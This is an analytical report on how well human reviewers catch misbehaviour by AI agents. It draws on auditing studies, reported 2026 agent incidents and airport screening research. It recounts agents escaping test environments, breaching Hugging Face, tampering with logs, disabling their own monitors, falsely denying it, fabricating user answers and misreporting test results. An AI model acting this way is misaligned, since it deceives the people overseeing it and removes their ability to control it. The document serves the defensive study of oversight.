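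The dispute over whether ordinary training makes models misleading doesn't change how people judged the answers in the study. With the passage in front of them and three minutes to check, people accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers and more than 40% of the wrong answers from the model before training. The study is reasonable evidence that people under time pressure miss convincing errors, but weak evidence about how often RLHF produces such errors. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

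The study also doesn't show that the models misled anybody deliberately. Nobody told them to, and the researchers didn't test whether a model chose a particular answer because of the evaluators' mistake. A model that has learned to argue fluently for whatever answer it picks would produce the same results.

Before Wen and colleagues' study, other researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs on purpose, and a probe could distinguish these programs from sound ones almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than chance on their own model. A method that catches planted misbehaviour in a seeded test can therefore fail on misbehaviour that arises in another way.

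In Google DeepMind's tests of a more direct kind of influence, its models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether researchers could find an aim that their colleagues had hidden in a model. The company trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what people wanted, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The researchers taught it 52 invented biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. They also trained the model to hide its aim of getting high scores when asked about it.

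Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the aim despite extensive efforts.

Three successes out of three are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%, by the formula used for seeded tests. All the teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other hidden aims. The difference between the three successful teams and the fourth is more interesting, although the fourth may just have been less skilled or less lucky. One exercise can't justify the confidence of Samuel Marks, who led the research and told VentureBeat that the company could probably catch hidden aims in all current cases, but might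 not be able to in future.

An engineer who reviews an agent's code is in a worse position than the team that failed. She usually can't access the agent's weights or training data, she has minutes rather than days, and nobody has told her there is something to find.

Researchers can't easily repeat the test of the four teams to get a better estimate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people who have learned the answer can't investigate the same model again, and that auditors vary in skill. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the model that Anthropic has since helped release for testing auditing methods, but it doesn't replicate the test itself.

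In a different exercise in January 2026, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and compared them with two it had not trained to do so (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who audits Anthropic's real models before release, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

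He identified all five correctly. He was more than 97% sure about each saboteur, and gave each of the others less than a 50% chance of being one. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its summary report and average scores. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but this evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it had fixed the problem.

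The agent would have needed less help in a real audit. All five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and Treutlein and colleagues say the agent could have identified the saboteurs without help if the comparison models had behaved as well as the released models.

More importantly, nobody had trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, and some of them stated their aim in their written reasoning. One refused an employee's improper request after reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn the model more freedom for real sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour. The exercise shows that an expert with good tools can find sabotage that the saboteur barely hides. Treutlein and colleagues suggest repeating it with subtler models that hide their aims and recognise tests.

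### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented real case began as a test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's models. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026.

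Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI investigated internally, then asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that it had already done so.

OpenAI, like Société Générale, had evidence it could have noticed and acted on long before the worst of the damage. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the agents' behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

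The number of agents made the attack harder to see. METR, an AI safety research organisation, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Checking every item for ten seconds would take one person about 194 hours. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that no single agent looked suspicious and that the danger was visible only in the group as a whole. Even a careful reviewer who checked one agent at a time could have missed the attack.

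In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had suitable tools but was not using them where the agents were most dangerous. As with the replay of its new monitors, OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for.

It is harder to say whether the agents knew they were doing something forbidden. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to a benchmark test, and may not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

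Arora says that about one in five of the agents involved tried to tamper with their own activity records to hide what they had done. An agent that breaks into a system may have misunderstood the limits of its task, but a misunderstanding doesn't explain well why it would hide the evidence. The agents seem to have been trying to do well in a test, and some of them used methods that they treated as forbidden. For a safety case, this counts as deliberate even if the agents had no wish to do harm, because hidden work is just as hard to review whatever the agent's reason for hiding it.

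Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent organisation, to examine only the events of 7–13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore explains how the agents worked together during the attack, but not why people at OpenAI didn't stop them in May or June.

### Other unauthorised acts in 2026

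OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found more. The table compares six cases, using accounts by The Indian Express, the Romanian news site Financiarul (*OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*) and The Pulse of NH (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

| What the agent did | Evidence that it recognised a limit | When OpenAI found or disclosed it |
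|---|---|---|
| Tried another route into Australia's Medicare website while collecting public figures on medical spending | The website had refused it access. | Disclosed after 23 September |
| Bought something it needed for a task, on 26 June, with a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it | Its reasoning raised the question of permission, then treated the money as probably abandoned. | Found in September |
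| Changed an organisation's internal system in June and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data | It didn't tell the evaluators what it had done. | Disclosed in October |
| Downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website in June | The website had blocked it, and its reasoning repeatedly questioned the ethics of continuing. | Disclosed in October |
| Switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team on 3 October | It considered whether to keep the safeguard, then took an unrelated instruction as permission. | Disclosed in October |
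| Removed its own monitor while moving a program | It considered whether to keep the monitor, and later told the user that it had not removed it. | Found on 6 October |

The written reasoning is useful evidence because it shows that an agent had at least registered the limit before crossing it, but it doesn't always explain why the agent went ahead. In the two October cases, the agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

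Another June case is easier to interpret. Financiarul describes an agent that used outside services to reach the web, although it knew it was not allowed to use the web. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over. This makes the behaviour hard to explain as a shortcut to finishing the task, though it could still be a habit left over from training.

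These were all OpenAI's agents, but The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also admitted that their agents tried to access websites in ways that went beyond their tasks. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, so some of those breaches may have gone undisclosed for about three months.

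People rarely noticed these acts in time to prevent them. OpenAI published four incidents from June in mid-October, but it had not found three of them until August or September, according to Financiarul. By then, the agent had spent the money and the data had left the organisations' systems. In the case of the 147,451 rows, noticing the agent's changes was not enough to stop it, because it kept its access even after the changes were undone.

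Automated checks didn't reliably help either. Another AI model graded the hospital-bed task, marking some answers right and others wrong, but it didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hypothesises that graders like this may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, because a grader that doesn't notice cheating rewards it. This would be the same process as training a model on human reviewers' approvals, except that a software reviewer may make millions of these judgements. In an incident dated 6 October, the model responsible for the automated check itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of a test's results.

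Human review can fail when it relies on an agent's own account of what it did. One programmer made the obvious check by asking the agent whether it had removed its monitor, and the agent falsely denied it. To catch the agent, somebody had to compare the new program with the old one.

Some of the warning signs were fairly simple. Arora argues that a monitoring system should have flagged an agent that was refused access and then tried another way. Agents constantly retry commands that fail for harmless reasons, such as a slow connection or a misspelt file name, so flagging every retry would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. A rule limited to refusals of permission might be manageable.

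Arora thinks current monitoring is especially likely to miss slow and persistent attempts, coordination between agents, changes to an agent's own logs, and the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. A person reading the logs would also have trouble catching these. METR also found that a system that checks each action and sends suspicious ones to a person could fail in several ways. The harmful action might never reach the system, the system might not recognise it, or the person might wrongly clear it.

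### Why the incidents don't give a detection rate

OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by mid-October. The first dates from January, and most happened in May or June. By 26 September, the company had also warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

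Like OpenAI's totals for misuse, these numbers include only acts that somebody eventually noticed, so none of them gives a detection rate.

The number of OpenAI's warnings isn't a count of deliberate acts. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that some models had used the internet in unintended ways or had lacked the ideal restrictions. If an agent visited a website that nobody had told it was off limits, the people who set up the test made the mistake. Several organisations could also have received warnings about the same agent.

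Even the delays are probably misleading, because they leave out acts that have not yet been found. Suppose agents commit 100 unauthorised acts in June, and the company finds ten of them a month. After four months, it has found 40, with an average delay of about two months. Once it has found all 100, the average will be about five months, because the other 60 will have taken longer to find. Delays of two or three months in OpenAI's June cases may therefore be shorter than the typical delay. Acts that nobody ever finds would not affect the average.

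The large number of incidents in May and June doesn't prove that agents behaved worse in those months. OpenAI may have searched the records from those months first because the Hugging Face attack grew out of activity during that period. It may also have prevented some later incidents by tightening its controls after July.

The incidents are good evidence about causes. A single case is enough to show that an agent can deny removing a monitor, or that a company can overlook signs of trouble for weeks. The incidents also show that a claim such as "our staff would notice within a day" was false at OpenAI in summer 2026.

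OpenAI's review could eventually produce something closer to a detection rate. The Indian Express reports that the company is using AI to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and Prokerala reports that the work could take months. If OpenAI picked test runs at random, examined them thoroughly and checked how many of the unauthorised acts it found had been reported at the time, it could estimate how often its original oversight caught such acts. The estimate would be too high if the review missed acts that the original oversight had also missed. It would also cover only one company's oversight, mostly of agents in tests, before the company changed its safeguards.

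### How common misleading behaviour is in ordinary sessions

Most companies use agents for everyday programming, with a person giving instructions and reading the results. One analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions looked for two kinds of misbehaviour in such work. In the first, an agent misrepresents its work to the user, for example by saying that tests passed when it never ran them. In the second, it weakens monitoring or review without permission.

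Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.8% contained a severe case of the first kind and 1.9% contained a severe case of the second. In some severe cases, agents put code into a project's main version without authorisation, falsely claimed that another agent had approved a change, or disabled a test after deciding in their reasoning that they shouldn't.

In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about how a product should work. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 answers came back empty. The agent invented an answer to each question, saved the answers to a file as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user caught this because the summary included answers to questions they had never been asked. Another engineer reviewing the file would have seen only a plausible list of decisions.

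An AI model judged the sessions, and the researchers checked samples of its work and had a second model challenge every severe case. They focused on removing false accusations, so they know less about what the judge missed. The judge could read the agent's commands and sometimes its reasoning, whereas many users read only the final message. The figures therefore estimate how often agents mislead people or weaken oversight, but do not measure how often people notice.

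They do help estimate the base rate, which the earlier illustration of 100,000 sessions set at one in 1,000. If 1.9% of sessions contain a severe case of weakened oversight, a much larger share of the sessions flagged by the same reviewers, with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, would be real cases.

| Base rate | Harmful sessions in 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
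|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1.9% | 1,900 | 1,520 | 4,905 | 24% |

Reviewers have good reason to take alarms seriously when about one in four is true. But the 80% detection rate is still an assumption. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers noticed only that share of the harmful sessions, they would find 258 and miss 1,642.

A company also shouldn't use 1.9% as the base rate for sabotage. The analysis counted a case as severe if its consequences were serious or the misbehaviour was blatant, so that figure includes agents that skipped a review to finish faster. Sabotage by an agent with a lasting hidden aim is probably much rarer, and the judge would be more likely to miss it. A company that wants to test its reviewers could plant both kinds of case, but it should report the results separately.

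## Whether reviewers can be helped to catch more

Planting known problems in ordinary work can help reviewers as well as test them, because people are better at finding things they see often. Many airports do this with threat image projection (TIP), which adds pictures of weapons and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage.

Before paying for this or any other remedy, a company should find out how it changes the reviewer's work, how much it helped in trials, and whether a saboteur could get around it.

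### Planted threats in airport luggage

Threat image projection (TIP) adds a fake gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item is fake. If it is, she inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

Threat image projection (TIP) is meant to reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a simple version of it on 102 students, who had to say whether a group of 12 shapes, mostly Ls, contained a T. Only one image in ten contained one. The researchers then added 50 images and showed the students the right answer after each of these. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images,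 and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less, so they weren't just flagging more images. They took about 8% longer to decide that an image contained no T.

In a later experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os, and the planted images helped most with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted images drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the planted letter, rather than making them inspect more of the shapes.

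A saboteur could exploit this by choosing a kind of flaw the company rarely plants, so the company should vary the kinds of flaws it plants and keep the list secret.

### How well the scores predict real performance

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019. They first calculated how many images a screener must see before her score says much about her. They used reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. A longer test is more reliable:

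r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of a test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training.

| Reliability | Images per screener, first six months | Images per screener, last six months |
|---|---|---|
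| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The screeners' scores rose, but the data don't show whether the screeners became more skilled or learned to recognise the airport's collection of images. Once most screeners find nearly all the planted items, the scores also no longer separate good screeners from very good ones.

Companies that test code reviewers would face the same problem with far fewer examples. Suppose RobotCorp plants 20 harmful changes a week and divides them among ten reviewers. If code review needed as many examples as baggage screening, giving each reviewer 93 would take about 11 months, and by then the company would probably be using a different AI model. RobotCorp could still estimate how well the reviewers do as a group, but it shouldn't discipline an engineer for missing three planted changes in a month.

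Buser and colleagues then compared the TIP scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests, and their odds of finding it were about 1.5 times as high for each increase of one standard deviation in TIP score. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

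The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more than the screener's score. The researchers' estimates imply that a screener with an average score has about an 82% chance of finding a gun in the easiest tests and a 35% chance in the hardest, at the same checkpoint and with the same type of machine. The airport's staff reviewed their difficulty ratings after learning the results, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, a smuggler would try to make the gun as hard to find as in the hardest tests.

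Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested whether planted images are easier to detect because they look artificial. About one image in six looked artificial; in one example, a bomb lay at an odd angle to the laptop, watch and belt in the same tray. They showed 600 images to 83 professional screeners and estimated that removing the poorly aligned images would lower the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

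Simple bags made a larger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left them out, the detection rate fell by about ten points. TIP puts threats into bags regardless of how complex they are, but the researchers think a terrorist would probably choose a complex one. A company that plants flaws at random places in its code would overestimate its reviewers in the same way, so it should report their results on the hardest code separately.

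TIP also doesn't measure some things a company would want to know. Buser and colleagues couldn't get a usable false-alarm rate from it, because screeners often reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle. It doesn't test whether staff would find the item when they search the bag. Screeners may even wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that the suspicious item isn't a planted one. Buser and colleagues therefore see TIP as an addition to covert tests with real items, not a replacement.

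The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, had trouble even collecting the scores. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), TSA policy requires managers to check TIP results every month and send anyone below a secret target for more training. But GAO found that some airports had failed to report their results over fiscal years 2009 to 2014, which it attributed to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading.

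TSA also replaces images that almost everyone recognises, and re-examines those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistic. This is sensible, but removing often-missed images could easily make the test too lenient. Screeners often miss both well-hidden bombs and badly made test images, so somebody has to check why they missed an image before removing it.

### Adding a second reviewer

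A second reviewer gives a company another chance to notice a problem. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence from visual search as inconclusive, because one study found that searching in pairs reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare and another found that it did not. They add that employing two people for every search may be too expensive.

Two reviewers who see the same information often have the same blind spots, so together they may do no better than one reviewer who is slightly more suspicious. Suppose one engineer catches 80% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A second engineer looks at the same screen and catches a quarter of the harmful changes the first missed. Together they catch 85% of harmful changes but wrongly flag 8% of harmless ones. If the first engineer had worked alone and lowered her threshold until she wrongly flagged 8%, she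 would have caught about 86%.

The second reviewer is more useful if she sees something the first doesn't. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check individual outputs as they appear from people who look for patterns across many outputs over days or weeks. One engineer could read the agent's change while another examines everything the agent has done that month and who asked for it. The deleted permission check might look harmless on its own but suspicious next to four similar deletions.

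A second reviewer also protects against a corrupt first one, even if both see the same screen. If the colleague who wants the customer records also needs approval from an engineer he can't choose, and she would catch 80% of such changes, his chance of success falls from 100% to 20%. The company loses this protection if he persuades her to approve the change as a favour, or if she assumes he has already checked it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that nobody review work whose approval would benefit them.

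### Judging the work before reading the explanation

An explanation can show a reviewer what to check, but it can also lead her to accept the AI's conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to accept an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and that explanations can have the same effect. In the antidepressant study that the EDPS cites, a simple explanation made clinicians less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

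Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before reading the agent's explanation. An engineer would receive the agent's change and the original request, and write down what the change does, what worries her and whether she would approve it. If she objects to a missing permission check, then approves the change after reading in the explanation that another service performs the check, the record shows which claim changed her mind, and somebody can verify it.

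This idea is reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues base it on earlier research and don't test it themselves. The trial of explanations that Barrett and colleagues planned for RobotCorp has no results yet.

A company could run a simpler test by recording reviewers' decisions on planted changes before and after they read the explanations. Suppose reviewers initially reject 50 out of 100 harmful changes. After reading the explanations, they approve 15 of those 50 and reject five they had approved. The explanations have reduced the detection rate from 50% to 40%. The company should then stop showing them before the final decision, or require proof of the claims in them. It should also check how many harmless changes reviewers would then reject, since a truthful explanation often clears up a misunderstanding.

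Having reviewers record a judgement before reading the explanation of a change should still help against a saboteur, who can then no longer direct their attention before they look at the work. But it helps only with problems they could notice unaided. The agent can also put its explanation inside the change, in comments or in the names it gives to parts of the code, where the company can't easily remove it. Some reviewers may start writing "looks fine" every time to get to the explanation sooner.

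### Training reviewers

Organisations often don't measure whether training makes reviewers better at telling harmful work from harmless work. GAO reports that TSA evaluated a few of its most important courses by asking participants questions such as whether they found the course helpful, and aimed for 90% of them to respond positively. For some courses it also gave exams or surveyed people months later. These methods don't measure whether screeners find more bombs, and TSA did not compare its results before and after training.

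Results may improve for reasons other than training. The screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied found more planted images over four years, but experience, better recruitment and familiarity with the images could also explain the increase. To measure the effect of training, a company would have to train a randomly chosen group of reviewers, then compare them with the rest on examples neither group has seen.

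Most training teaches people to recognise known threats, so a saboteur can evade detection by using an unknown one. Reviewers can instead be taught what harmless things look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, researchers trained novices to recognise 14 kinds of item that passengers may carry. Across four experiments, the novices searched simulated bags effectively by looking for anything that didn't belong to one of those kinds.

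An engineer trained this way would learn how a customer export normally works, including who runs it and where it checks their permission. She could then notice that something was missing without having seen that kind of sabotage before. This should work better against a saboteur than teaching her a list of known tricks, though he can still try to make his change look normal. The experiments used novices and simulated bags, so they don't show that experienced screeners or code reviewers would improve.

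Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to keep doing some of the underlying work without AI, so that they don't forget how to judge it. An engineer might write one feature a month this way. This would probably do little for her detection rate in the first month, but it could keep that rate from falling over several years, a benefit that a short trial wouldn't measure.

### Help from AI systems

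An AI assistant can read every line of a change and point the reviewer to anything suspicious, so she can spend her time on a few passages instead of skimming thousands of lines.

Anthropic's 2026 tests suggest that such help can be substantial, but that people and AI systems don't automatically complement each other. The human testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check on dangerous commands. But in the exercise with sabotaging models, an expert found evidence in the automated agent's transcripts that was missing from the agent's summary. Neither test involved harm that anyone had tried hard to hide.

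An assistant can also make a reviewer worse at finding the flaws that the assistant misses. Suppose an engineer working alone catches 40% of harmful flaws. With an assistant, she reads only the passages it flags, so she recognises 90% of the real flaws in those passages but catches none of the flaws elsewhere.

| Kind of flaw | Flagged by the assistant | Caught by the engineer alone | Caught by the engineer with the assistant |
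|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 70% | 40% | 63% |
| Flaw that the assistant tends to overlook | 10% | 40% | 9% |

If the company tested the engineer only on ordinary mistakes, it would conclude that the assistant had helped her a great deal. It would not see that she had become less likely to catch problems the assistant overlooks, which a saboteur who knew about them could exploit. The company can partly prevent this by having her read some of the work before she sees what the assistant flagged, but that uses some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

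The risk is greatest when the assistant is built on the same model as the agent it checks. If the agent deletes the permission check because it doesn't understand what the check is for, an assistant with the same gap will probably accept the deletion. If training has given the model a forbidden aim, both copies may have it, and the assistant may have a reason to stay silent. Using a model from another developer should reduce this risk, but the two developers may have trained their models on much of the same data, so the company still has to test whether the assistant catches the agent's own kinds of mistakes.

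A test should also count the assistant's false warnings, because an engineer who has dismissed ten in a row may not look carefully at the next.

### Protecting the reviewers and their tools

Every tool that helps reviewers also gives an attacker something new to interfere with. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a computer system that a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent might attack. The researchers, several from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, set out general categories of threat and matched them to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues described.

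| General threat | What the overseer may lose | Defences that Ditz and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody acts under the overseer's identity. | Control over what happens in her name | Encryption, and training to recognise manipulation |
| Somebody alters the AI system or its data. | An accurate understanding of the system | Clear records of the system's components and training data |
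| Somebody bribes or threatens the overseer. | The intention or freedom to prevent harm | Conflict-of-interest rules and safe ways to report pressure |
| Somebody makes the oversight tools unavailable. | The information or power she needs to intervene | Monitoring and filtering of network traffic |
| The AI system gains more authority than it should have. | The power to stop it | Monitoring for intrusions |

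Ditz and colleagues also recommend that an independent team regularly attack the whole arrangement to find its weaknesses. This matters because the other remedies assume that reviewers receive accurate information and that their decisions take effect. An engineer with perfect judgement can't help if somebody has altered the log she reads or uses her account to approve changes.

The paper is a theoretical analysis, so it doesn't show how likely each threat is or how much the defences reduce it. But some of the threats have already occurred. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had switched off alerts to the security team and another had removed its own monitor. This is a problem for the people who relied on those safeguards, even if the agents weren't trying to evade oversight.

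The company also has to protect what it knows about its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review or stop asking for more information, since both could mean that they are getting tired. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. A saboteur could also use it to submit a change when reviewers are tired. The list of planted flaws is just as sensitive, since anyone who has it can see which flaws the reviewers are practising on and which ones the company hasn't thought of.

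### What the extra checking costs

Most of these remedies take time from people who are already too busy and limit how long each person can work. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the European Union allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. A company that followed a similar rule would need several reviewers to cover an afternoon.

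Some remedies catch more harm but create too many alarms to be practical. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether the target was present. This eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, but people had to pick something out of every image. When other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item was the target, the extra misses came back.

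Reviewers also resent work that seems pointless. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, some participants preferred to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. An engineer who did the same would leave the most complicated changes for last, and those are the changes in which a saboteur would want to hide sabotage. Mitchell and colleagues instead suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do without approval and saving experts' attention for the rest. They also suggest grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together.

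A rough calculation can show when an extra review is worth its cost. Suppose the review costs $50 and wrongly delays 5% of harmless changes, at $200 per delay, for a total of about $60 per change. If one change in 1,000 is harmful and the review raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points, it prevents one harmful change for every 5,000 changes reviewed. It then pays for itself if a harmful change would cost more than $300,000 on average. If the review raises detection by only five points because a saboteur knows how to avoid it, that threshold rises to $1.2 million.

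By this measure, a company shouldn't ask a second engineer to approve a new button colour, but it might for a change to who can export the customer file or how fast a robot arm can move. The case for a second review is strongest when nobody could undo the harm. The company should decide which changes need one by looking at what they can affect, not at how the person or agent submitting them describes them, because the colleague would label his change as routine maintenance. It should also give the full review to a random sample of the changes that seem minor, since he may have found a way for one of those to reach the customer file.
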